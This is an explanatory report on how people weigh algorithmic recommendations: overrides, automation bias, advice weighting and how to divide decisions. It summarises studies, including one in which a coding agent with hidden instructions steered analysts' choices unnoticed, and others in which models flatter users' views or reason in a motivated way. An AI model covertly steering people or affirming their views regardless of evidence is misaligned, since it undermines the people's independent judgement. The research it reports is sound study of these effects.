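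Overconfidence can also look like algorithm aversion. In a hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, described in the same introduction, 34% of managers delegated the choice of worker to an algorithm. When managers received feedback on how well they had chosen workers themselves, the figure rose to 50%. Some had apparently been overestimating their own judgement, and information about the algorithm alone would not have corrected that.

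On this evidence, a firm shouldn't assume that its staff dislike algorithms in general. But the conditions that produced aversion in the laboratory are common at work. Staff often see the tool make mistakes, they can use their own judgement instead, and many are experts.

### When overriding adds value

The car-parts buyers' success with new products shows that private information can be valuable. In a later experiment at a chain in the same industry, letting staff adjust the forecasts used by the tool increased profits. Some overrides also make up for details missing from the model. At Alibaba's warehouses, for example, workers fitted some orders into smaller boxes than the software recommended, because the software did not account for which items could be folded.

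A tool may also not account for the effort its recommendations require from the user, so overriding them can be reasonable for that person but bad for the organisation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study in which doctors reordered their tasks to group similar ones, which reduced the mental effort of switching but may have lowered their long-run productivity. Hotel managers may similarly leave a price unchanged because updating it takes effort.

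Evidence from lending suggests that disagreement can improve on the decisions of a tool that is already accurate. In a field experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), people evaluated loan applications with an algorithm's help. The researchers varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. In all four combinations, the evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

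Following the algorithm was usually the right decision. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the improvement came from evaluators correcting its errors in a fairly small number of cases. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The most useful sign of an error was a contradiction in the algorithm's output, such as a recommendation to reject a borrower when the factors it highlighted were mostly favourable. Evaluators were more likely to disagree in such cases, and more likely to be right when they did. Their corrections reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who later defaulted.

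Other lending studies help show when human judgement is likely to add value. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a randomised experiment on car loans, found that algorithmic underwriting made 10.2% more profit than the human process and had 6.8% lower default rates. The experiment compared an algorithm with people, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a combination can beat both. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied small-business loans for which officers made the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they had collected more soft information (knowledge that is hard to put into a database, such as an impression of the owner) and less when their own interests differed from the lender's.

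### Sorting overrides by cause

An organisation that wants to reduce bad overrides has to separate them from good ones. It can do this by sorting its logged overrides into those based on private information, those that serve a different goal, and those caused by bias.

The log should contain the recommendation, the final decision and, for a sample of cases, the choice staff made before they saw the recommendation. Without that earlier choice, as Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out about Zara, nobody can tell whether a manager who followed the recommendation was persuaded by it or already had the same price in mind. Staff who override the tool should write down their reason before the outcome is known. The reason should be a fact that someone could check, such as "a supplier says that orders have doubled", rather than "market knowledge". The log should also keep the inputs the tool used,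 so that an analyst can check whether they already included that fact.

Stated reasons can be rationalisations, so the next step is to test them against results. The car-parts chain's method is to group the overrides by reason and carry out the tool's recommendation anyway in a random half of each group. The random split is needed because people may override in the harder cases, which makes comparing overridden cases with accepted ones unreliable.

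Suppose a parts retailer does this with 1,000 overrides for each of three reasons. The table shows how results differed between the cases where it honoured the override and those where it followed the tool:

| Buyer's reason for keeping the part | Profit per case | Complaints per 100 cases | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier expects demand to rise | +€14 | No change | Information |
| Regular customers would be annoyed | −€9 | 3 fewer | Different goal |
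| It still sells now and then | −€12 | No change | Bias |

If the standard deviation of profit is €60 per case, differences of less than about €8 could easily be due to chance. A firm with only a few dozen overrides for each reason would therefore learn very little from this test.

The first group improves results on the tool's own objective. The firm should keep allowing these overrides and find out whether it can give the tool the suppliers' information directly.

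The second group gives up profit for another benefit, in this case €900 per 100 cases to avoid three complaints, or €300 per complaint. Whoever is responsible for the objective can decide whether that is worth it. If it is, the tool should take complaints into account, which will make many of these overrides unnecessary. If it isn't, the buyers need to be told that the firm disagrees with their priorities, not that they misjudged demand.

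For the third group, the analyst should look for positive evidence of bias as well as a loss of profit. One test is to compare each override with what the old rule of thumb would have recommended. At Zara, that would mean checking how many overrides matched the price cuts implied by the run-out week. Another is to check whether overrides become more common after the tool makes an obvious error, even on products where it is still accurate. Giving the same case and facts to a second person can also show whether the override depends on who decides.

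Some overrides can't go into a random test, such as those that prevent an injury or a breach of the law. A firm that can test only a few can start with those its own model predicts will be most costly, as Zalando did, though the results will not represent overrides in general. An override that loses money and has no clear explanation should stay in a separate group until someone has asked the person who made it why. It may have had a benefit that nobody recorded, such as the time that Zara's managers saved by merging categories.

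## Why people accept poor recommendations

Overrides are easy to find in a log, but an accepted bad recommendation looks the same there as an accepted good one. People can therefore accept bad recommendations for years without their organisation noticing.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

Research on automation bias began in aviation in the 1990s, when cockpit computers were taking over tasks such as calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka distinguished errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A baker makes an error of commission if they bake six trays of pastries because the tool recommends it, even though they know that the school next door is closed. If they rely on the tool's stock alerts and don't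 notice that the flour is running out, that is an error of omission.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator. Half of them had a computer that monitored the plane's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right. When the computer failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. When the computer recommended a wrong action that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

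*Automation*, a NASA report on this kind of comparison, attributes the omissions to the aid rather than to general complacency, because people without it caught the same events. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly, so its overall value depends on how often it fails. An aid that raised the response rate by 2 percentage points when it worked and lowered it by 38 when it failed would reduce the overall rate if it failed on more than 5% of events.

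Professional pilots used to automated cockpits also made both kinds of error in simulator flights run by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Warning some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but those who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. When explaining their decisions afterwards, the pilots often remembered seeing confirming signals that had not been there.

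### Automation bias, anchoring and reasonable trust

Accepting advice without checking it can be sensible. Suppose a recommendation is wrong with probability $e$, a check would reveal the error with probability $s$, the error would cost $L$, and the check costs $k$. Checking is worthwhile when

$$e \times s \times L > k.$$

Suppose a wrong recommendation costs a parts buyer €500, and a check costs €6 of working time and reveals 80% of errors. If the tool is wrong once in 50 cases, a check saves €8 on average, which is more than it costs, so a buyer who never checks is making a mistake. If the tool is wrong once in 100 cases, a check saves only €4, and never checking is the right choice. The buyer should use the error rate for the kind of case at hand. The car-parts chain's tool did worse than the chain's buyers on new products, so its average accuracy would have been a poor reason to trust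 it on those products.

Anchoring can affect even people who check a tool's recommendation. Suppose a buyer would have ordered 150 items, but the tool wrongly recommends 225. Ordering 225 without looking at the evidence is automation bias. A buyer who studies the evidence and still orders 190 may have anchored on the tool's number. But it is also sensible to move part of the way towards a recommendation when the tool may draw on information the buyer lacks, so the clearest evidence of anchoring comes from numbers that people know are worthless. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the roll influenced the sentence they chose. Anchoring can't explain errors of omission, where the tool gives no number.

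### Pathologists and a fallible AI

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first estimated alone, then again two weeks later with an AI model's estimates on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI model was real, and it was highly accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest.

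The experts were more accurate overall with the AI. But in about 7% of the aided estimates (roughly 40 of 560), an expert who had been on the correct side of a 25% threshold moved to the wrong side, where the AI's figure also was. This error was possible only when the expert started out right and the AI was wrong, which rules out most of the 560 estimates. If that was the situation in, say, 20% of cases, the experts moved to the AI's side in about a third of them.

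Some of the 40 may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert might say 24% one day and 27% two weeks later, crossing the threshold through ordinary inconsistency. Because nobody repeated the task unaided, the experiment can't show how often that happened.

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring with a regression:

$$\text{aided estimate} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{first estimate} + b_2 \times \text{AI's figure}.$$

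In the regression, the AI's figure had nearly as much weight ($b_2$) as the expert's own first estimate, and its weight was greater under time pressure. This weight probably overstates the AI's influence. Even experts who never saw the AI's figure would produce a positive $b_2$, because an accurate figure helps to predict their second estimates. If the AI's figures and the first estimates were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, the regression would give them equal weight even if the AI had no influence. The time limit could raise $b_2$ in the same way, by making the first estimates less accurate. The gain in accuracy suggests that the AI did have some influence, though practice may also have contributed to the gain.

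Experts did not overturn more correct judgements under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. In earlier medical research that Rosbach and colleagues review, clinicians across several specialties also abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases, and a meta-analysis found that wrong advice raised the likelihood of an incorrect judgement by 26%.

### Effort and expertise

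Disagreeing with a machine often takes more work than agreeing. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The strongest predictor of performance was a participant's attitude to AI, measured a week earlier, with sceptical participants catching more errors.

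If an override log requires staff to write down a reason only when they disagree with the tool, agreeing becomes the easier option. A firm can reduce this imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances.

Expertise offers some protection against poor recommendations, but not reliably. In the pathology experiment, experts with more experience and more confidence in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. Requarth describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers. The six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection, although six is a small group. In another experiment, estate agents anchored on a manipulated listing price just as much as students did. Many students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it.

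Awareness of bias may not help much. When researchers gave people biased autocomplete suggestions for essays on social issues, the writers' attitudes moved towards the suggestions whether or not they were warned. This raises doubts about rules that rely on awareness, such as the EU AI Act's provision that people overseeing high-risk systems should be able to stay alert to automation bias.

### When either answer is defensible

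Experiments on automation bias require tasks with a right answer, so that accepting a wrong recommendation counts as an error. Many of the choices in setting up an optimisation problem have no single right answer. For example, a delivery firm can reasonably measure speed by its average delivery time or by the time its slowest tenth of deliveries take.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), studied choices of this kind at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They asked 50 analysts to use the coding agent Claude Code to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advisory service. The analysts had to decide how to measure productivity, which statistical method to use, which farms to include, how to weight them, and whether to recommend expanding the service or ending it. For each of these five decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible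 options the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This means they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it. The direct effect on the final recommendation was only 17 points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

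The analytical decisions also affected the recommendation indirectly. The cooperative wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, and each decision could move the estimated gain by several percentage points. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four analytical decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who keeps the final decision can therefore have less control than it seems if a tool has already chosen what to measure.

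When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Following the agent could be reasonable when two options were equally defensible, since taking a competent colleague's suggestion saves time and does little harm. But KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that analysts also gave up positions they had already taken. When the agent opposed an analyst's position, the analyst switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed.

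The trial has several limits, which KIberblick also lists. It used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Most importantly, the agent had instructions to take a side, so the result measures how far an agent can steer people, not how often it does so in ordinary use.

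The agent may also have made the analysts' work much better. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. But according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), only 11 analysts worked without AI, and they did so by choice. The two groups may therefore have differed in other ways.

### Biases in the recommendation itself

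Language models learn from human writing and feedback, so their advice can contain the biases that a firm hoped to avoid by using a tool. In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar* (2025), Yang Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 human biases that matter in operations management. They used classic psychology problems and versions of them about inventory and other business decisions. The models' answers showed the human bias in almost half of the experiments. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with a mathematical solution, but more biased on problems that depend on preferences, such as how much risk to take.

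Both models are now old, and a current model can write a program that solves the newsvendor problem exactly. The result for preferences is harder to dismiss as out of date, because better mathematics alone can't establish how much risk a particular client wants to take.

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes experiments that changed the claim an agent was investigating. In all three subject areas, agents concluded that the claim was true most often when it matched the model's existing beliefs, and least often when it contradicted them. The rate was in between for versions with the recognisable subject removed. Using prior knowledge is reasonable in itself, but a manager who shares the model's belief may take the agent's conclusion as new evidence for it, and so count the same belief twice.

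*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports another experiment, in which two coding agents were told to look among defensible analyses for the result that best supported a hypothesis. One agent's conclusions changed almost completely, although its statistical estimates barely moved. The other's conclusions hardly changed. A manager who read only the first agent's summary would have been misled, even though the numbers behind it were much the same as before. For an optimisation tool, the lesson is to compare the written recommendation with the solver's output.

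Models can also favour the user's existing view. Requarth cites a 2026 study of 11 models that affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. When a language model formulates the problem for a solver, this tendency can affect the objective and the inputs.

### Several reviewers using one model

Organisations often guard against individual error by asking several people, which works best when their errors are independent. If three reviewers each miss 10% of mistakes of a particular kind, and their errors are independent, all three will miss 1 in 1,000 of those mistakes. If they instead all accept the judgement of one model that also misses 10%, all three will miss 100 in 1,000.

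The same applies to averaging. Suppose $n$ reviewers each make an estimate whose error has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0$, ten reviewers reduce the variance to a tenth of its original value. With $\rho = 0.5$, they reduce it only to 55%, which is slightly worse than averaging two independent reviewers, and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below half.

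Analysts who use the same AI model are likely to get correlated advice. When the Anthropic researchers ran their agent without telling it which side to favour, it chose the same combination of five options, out of 32 possible, in 91% of runs. If analysts would otherwise split evenly on each of four analytical decisions, but each follows the model's default 86% of the time on every decision, two analysts will make the same four choices about a third of the time, instead of once in 16. Their agreement would look like independent confirmation, but much of it would come from the model. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) similarly found that agents meant to represent individual people gave more similar responses than the people themselves.

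Giving reviewers the same suggestions can also mislead a firm that measures quality by how often they agree. Beck and colleagues point out that people who check the same machine-made labels may agree because they have accepted the same errors.

Using different models helps only if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, on one large set of tests, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A firm that wants independent reviews should have at least one person record a judgement before seeing any model's output.

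### Loss of skill

People can catch a tool's errors only if they still know how to do the task. Relying on a tool may gradually take away the practice they need to maintain that skill, but few studies have measured this effect in people who were already skilled.

Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) describes research by the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner, whose team had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. These are the skills a person needs to supervise a machine. However, the team had no earlier test results for the same pilots, so the experiment can't show how much skill they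 had lost.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics before and after they introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Loss of skill could explain the fall, but the study was not a randomised experiment, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could also explain it.

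In theory, a loss of skill could outweigh the benefit of a better tool. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and its user catches 80% of the errors, leaving 1% of decisions wrong. The firm then replaces it with a tool that is wrong in only 2% of cases. If the user gets less practice and now catches only 40% of the errors, 1.2% of decisions will be wrong, more than before. The 40% is an assumption, and whether this happens in practice depends on how fast skill declines. A firm can measure the decline by regularly giving staff a few cases to decide without the tool, including some with known answers.

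## How people weigh a recommendation against their own judgement

People can only accept or refuse a tool's recommendation to approve a loan or remove a part from a store. When a tool recommends a number, such as a price or an order quantity, they often choose a value between that number and their own first estimate.

### The advice weight

The advice weight measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the recommendation:

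$$w = \frac{\text{final decision} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{recommendation} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

Suppose a buyer would have ordered 150 items, sees a recommendation of 225 and orders 180. The recommendation was 75 items above the buyer's own figure, and the buyer raised the order by 30, so the advice weight is 30/75, or 0.4. A buyer who ignores the tool has a weight of 0, and one who follows it exactly has a weight of 1.

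The best weight depends on how accurate the two estimates are. Suppose that both are unbiased, meaning right on average, and that their errors are independent. If the person's errors have variance $\sigma_p^2$ and the tool's have variance $\sigma_t^2$, the error of the final estimate has variance

$$(1-w)^2\sigma_p^2 + w^2\sigma_t^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

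$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_t^2}.$$

With error variances of 4 for the tool and 16 for the person, the tool should get a weight of 16/20, or 0.8. Other weights do worse:

| Advice weight | Error variance of the final estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 (person alone) | 16 |
| 1/3 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 (tool alone) | 4 |

Giving equal weight to one's own estimate and the tool's recommendation is far better than ignoring the tool but worse than following it completely. A person improves on the tool only by giving its recommendation a weight between 0.6 and 1.

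If both estimates come from the same sales figures, their errors will probably be correlated. With a correlation of $\rho$, the best weight becomes

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_p^2 - \rho\,\sigma_p\sigma_t}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_t^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_p\sigma_t}.$$

In the example, a correlation of 0.5 raises the best weight on the recommendation from 0.8 to 1. Including the person's estimate then does not improve accuracy, even though that estimate is unbiased.

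People usually give advice less weight than this. They typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, according to earlier research cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). In a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found average weights of 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert. Advice from several sources still reduced the participants' average error by 34% to 41%, depending on the block of tasks.

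A weight of 0.4 on advice is too low for someone whose adviser is much more accurate, but close to right for someone about as accurate as the adviser. People also don't always discount advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments in which participants almost stopped declining to answer when they had access to AI advice, although the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants asked the AI less often and declined to answer somewhat more often.

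### Naive advice weighting

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's using nearly fixed weights, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. They call this naive advice weighting. The weight a person gives the algorithm can therefore be about right on average while most of their decisions are wrong.

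Suppose a tool forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products, and a manager forecasts 75 for each. For the first product, the manager knows that a customer has cancelled an order for 30 units, which the tool still counts. The manager subtracted those 30 units from a less accurate starting figure of 105. The best forecast subtracts them from the tool's 100, which gives 70. For the second product, the manager has no extra information and has made a less accurate estimate from the same sales history, so the best forecast is the tool's 100.

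A manager who averages the two forecasts predicts 87.5 for both products. That is 17.5 too high for the first and 12.5 too low for the second. The advice weight is 0.5 in both cases, but the manager relies on the tool too much in one and too little in the other.

Changing the weight doesn't solve the problem. With a weight of $w$, the manager predicts $75 + 25w$ for each product, which is $5 + 25w$ too high for the first and $25 - 25w$ too low for the second. The two errors add up to 30 units for any weight between 0 and 1. If the firm persuades the manager to trust the tool more and the weight rises to 0.8, the errors become 25 and 5. If it warns the manager about the tool's mistakes and the weight falls to 0.2, they become 10 and 20.

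The right answer for the first product is 70, which is below both 75 and 100, so no average of the two can produce it. The manager has to subtract the cancelled order from the tool's 100. The same method works for the second product, where there is nothing to subtract.

In an online experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Naive advice weighting increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. Participants stayed too close to the algorithm's predictions when their private information was valuable, and moved too far from them when that information wasn't.

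In a second experiment, telling users which inputs the algorithm used reduced prediction error by 25%. This helped even when users couldn't see how the algorithm combined the inputs. A list of inputs lets the manager work out whether the cancelled order is private information. If the list includes this morning's cancellations, the tool's 100 already allows for the lost order, and subtracting 30 would count it twice.

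A third experiment added an intervention to stop people averaging and get them to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, and error fell by 34%. A 17% cut in error would undo a 20% increase, and a 38% cut would undo a 61% increase, so the effects of both interventions are large relative to the problem. The figures come from separate experiments, though, so they don't show precisely how much the third experiment's intervention adds to the second's.

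Researchers running an experiment like this know what private information each participant has. At work, a manager may not know whether a feeling that sales will be slow is based on anything real. A firm could ask managers to change the tool's forecast only when they can name a fact and put a size on it, such as "cancelled order, minus 30", or it could collect such facts and feed them to the tool. But some experienced staff notice things they can't put into words, and a strict version of the rule would exclude that knowledge.

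### Pension choices in South Korea

The best way to invest a pension depends partly on how much risk the owner wants, whereas a sales forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance between eleven investment products. The participants then saw an AI system's recommended portfolio and could revise their own. A simulation of each person's chosen portfolio determined a small cash bonus.

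Each participant saw one of two portfolio recommendations, assigned at random. The aggressive one came from GPT-4 Turbo and put 30% of the money into one very risky product. The conservative one came from GPT-4o and put 5% into the same product. The aggressive portfolio's expected return was 3.1 percentage points higher, and its standard deviation was 6.3 points higher. Half of the participants also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommendation.

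Using two recommendations avoids a weakness of the advice weight. As with the pathologists, people who get a second look may change their answers for reasons unrelated to the advice. Because both groups had a second look, a difference between their final portfolios must come from the difference in what they were advised. Choi and colleagues call the share of that difference that reaches people's portfolios the pass-through:

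$$\text{pass-through} = \frac{\text{difference between the groups' final portfolios}}{\text{difference between the recommendations}}.$$

They estimated it at 37% (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). For example, the recommendations differed by 20 percentage points in the share going to very risky products, and the final portfolios differed by about 8 points.

Individual responses varied widely. After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards it. The average advice weight among those who revised was 0.51. Including the 19% who changed nothing, each counted as zero, lowers the average to 0.41, which is not typical of either group.

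The written rationale had no detectable effect on pass-through, which was 41% with it and 32% without. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18), but the standard errors imply a 95% interval for the gap of about −4 to 22 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect.

After the task, 27% of participants said that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but this was true of only 3%. Participants who were wrong about this moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They may have moved less because they overrated their own portfolios, or they may have praised their portfolios afterwards to justify moving less.

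A pass-through of 37% is neither too high nor too low in itself, because someone who wants a safe pension has good reason to ignore an aggressive recommendation. But it does mean that an arbitrary difference in advice can affect how much risk people take. Both models had worked from the same product information. When each model was given the same request 100 times, GPT-4 Turbo's most common portfolio came up only 32 times and GPT-4o's only 16 times. Two savers with identical preferences could therefore end up with different pensions because they asked different models, or asked the same model on different occasions.

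The advice came from frontier models of spring 2024, which are now well out of date. Current models may give more consistent recommendations. The older models' age matters less for the pass-through, because participants knew only that the advice came from an AI system and were responding to the portfolio in front of them. But people have had much more experience of AI since then and may now weigh its advice differently.

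### Radiologists and evidence counted twice

Professionals can also be bad at combining their own judgement with a machine's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. Along with each X-ray, the researchers showed them an AI's probability estimates, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five chest specialists.

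The AI was given only the X-ray, but it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, the average gap between their own estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average distance from the panel's verdict by 4%, so they could use information that the AI lacked.

Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. The average effect concealed this difference. Extra information can't make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's predictions with their own judgement incorrectly.

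Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's reading as independent evidence, although both they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. The researchers described this with a model based on odds, where the odds of a probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$:

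$$\log(\text{final odds}) = d \times \log(\text{own odds}) + b \times \log\left(\frac{\text{odds from the AI's figure}}{\text{odds from the base rate}}\right).$$

The base rate is how common the condition is among the patients. If the two readings were independent, an ideal reasoner would have $b = d = 1$. In the version that best fitted the data, $d$ was 0.88 and $b$ was only 0.26.

Suppose that 20% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a shadow on an X-ray puts the probability at 50%. The AI reports 40%, entirely because of the same shadow. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. But 40% is twice the base rate, so it looks like further evidence for the condition. Someone who treated it as independent and gave it full weight would multiply the odds by

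$$\frac{0.4/0.6}{0.2/0.8} \approx 2.67$$

and arrive at 73%. With $b = 0.26$, the radiologist arrives at 56%, which is still too high.

Now suppose the AI reports 2% because of evidence that the radiologist missed. Full weight would correctly reduce the probability from 50% to about 8%, but with $b = 0.26$ it falls only to 34%. The same weight is too large for evidence that the radiologist has already counted and too small for new evidence.

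The model reproduced the harm from uncertain AI figures, which a version with automation neglect alone could not. But it only describes the radiologists' answers, and other processes could produce similar ones. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested a model of the same type on 377 Americans who judged from photographs whether people were over 21. An AI assistant then told them only which answer was more likely. Participants barely changed their judgement when the assistant agreed with a confident first judgement, and changed it most when the assistant contradicted one. The radiologist model predicts smaller changes when the first judgement is confident and larger ones when it is uncertain.

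Two simpler rules fitted the participants' average responses better. One moves everybody a fixed fraction of the way towards the same number, much as in naive advice weighting. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict, since the radiologists were professionals and saw exact probabilities. A firm should therefore not assume that its staff will have weights like 0.26 and 0.88. The AI in the radiology experiment was also an academic model from 2019, and 48% of the radiologists improved on average with its help.

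People can also give a tool too little weight for different reasons. In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, Alex Moehring said that the radiologists mostly undervalued the AI, whereas the fact-checkers in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) mostly overrated their own information. Evidence of the tool's accuracy addresses the first mistake, and feedback on people's own accuracy addresses the second. Neither would stop people from double-counting information that both they and the tool have used. Moehring suggests addressing this by training AI tools to focus on information their users are not already looking at.

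### Experts, novices and fixed weights

Another explanation for poor reliance on AI is that different people make opposite mistakes. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews research suggesting that experts tend to rely too little on AI and novices too much, mainly because of how competent they feel. If so, a firm should encourage its experts to trust the tool and its novices to question it. But if people give advice the same weight in every case, each person makes both mistakes and needs help telling good advice from bad.

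Both explanations could be true. An expert might always put a weight of 0.2 on the tool's recommendation, and a novice a weight of 0.8. The expert's larger error would then be on the second product above, where the tool was right, and the novice's would be on the first, where the tool had missed the cancellation. Moving both to 0.5 would make them agree, but each person's errors would still total 30 units.

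A firm whose decision log includes some first estimates can check whether each person gives recommendations a fixed weight by calculating that weight separately for cases with and without private information. Similar weights in both groups suggest naive advice weighting. However, asking for a first estimate might itself encourage people to average, because it gives them a number to average with the recommendation.

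The advice weight is unreliable when the first estimate and the recommendation are close. Someone who starts at 100, sees a recommendation of 102 and chooses 105 has a weight of 2.5, although all three numbers are nearly the same. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* therefore excludes gaps of less than five units and sets weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. Excluding small gaps is sensible, but limiting the weights would hide some of the best decisions. The manager who correctly forecasts 70 after the cancelled order has moved down from 75, away from the tool's 100, which gives a weight of −0.2. A firm that recorded this as zero would conclude that the manager had ignored the tool, when the manager had started from its forecast and corrected it.

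## Deciding what to automate and adjusting the advice that remains

A firm can avoid many errors by changing what it asks people to do. It can let the tool make the decision, so that people have no recommendation to weigh, or it can ask them only for facts that the tool lacks, so that they have less to weigh.

### Four ways to divide the decision

With full automation, the tool's answer takes effect without anyone's approval. With selective automation, its answer takes effect only in cases where the tool is reliable, and people decide the rest. People can also adjust the tool's inputs, such as its demand forecast, and leave the calculation to the tool. With human control of the output, people see a finished recommendation and make the final decision.

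The newsvendor problem shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose again that each item costs 3 francs and sells for 12, and that demand is usually anywhere from 0 to 300, so the best order is 225. On one day in five, the manager knows about an event that will raise demand by 40, which makes the best order 265. The tool doesn't have this information, so it recommends 225 every day.

Like Schweitzer and Cachon's students, the manager starts from average demand and moves 36% of the way to the best order. After seeing the recommendation, the manager moves 40% of the way from that order to the recommended one. If the firm asks only for an adjustment to the forecast, the manager makes one on event days and misjudges the extra demand by 20 items. The table shows the average loss in francs a day, compared with the best possible orders. The last column repeats the calculation for an event that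 raises demand by 100.

| Division of the decision | Event adds 40 | Event adds 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 6.4 | 40.0 |
| Tool orders on ordinary days, manager on event days | 8.0 | 18.9 |
| Manager adjusts the forecast, tool orders | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Manager orders every day after seeing the recommendation | 21.3 | 32.2 |

With the smaller event, full automation does better than letting the manager order, because the manager's ordering bias costs more than their knowledge is worth. Letting the manager order does better with the larger event, where the knowledge is worth more than the bias costs. Adjusting the forecast does best in both columns because it combines the manager's knowledge with the tool's arithmetic.

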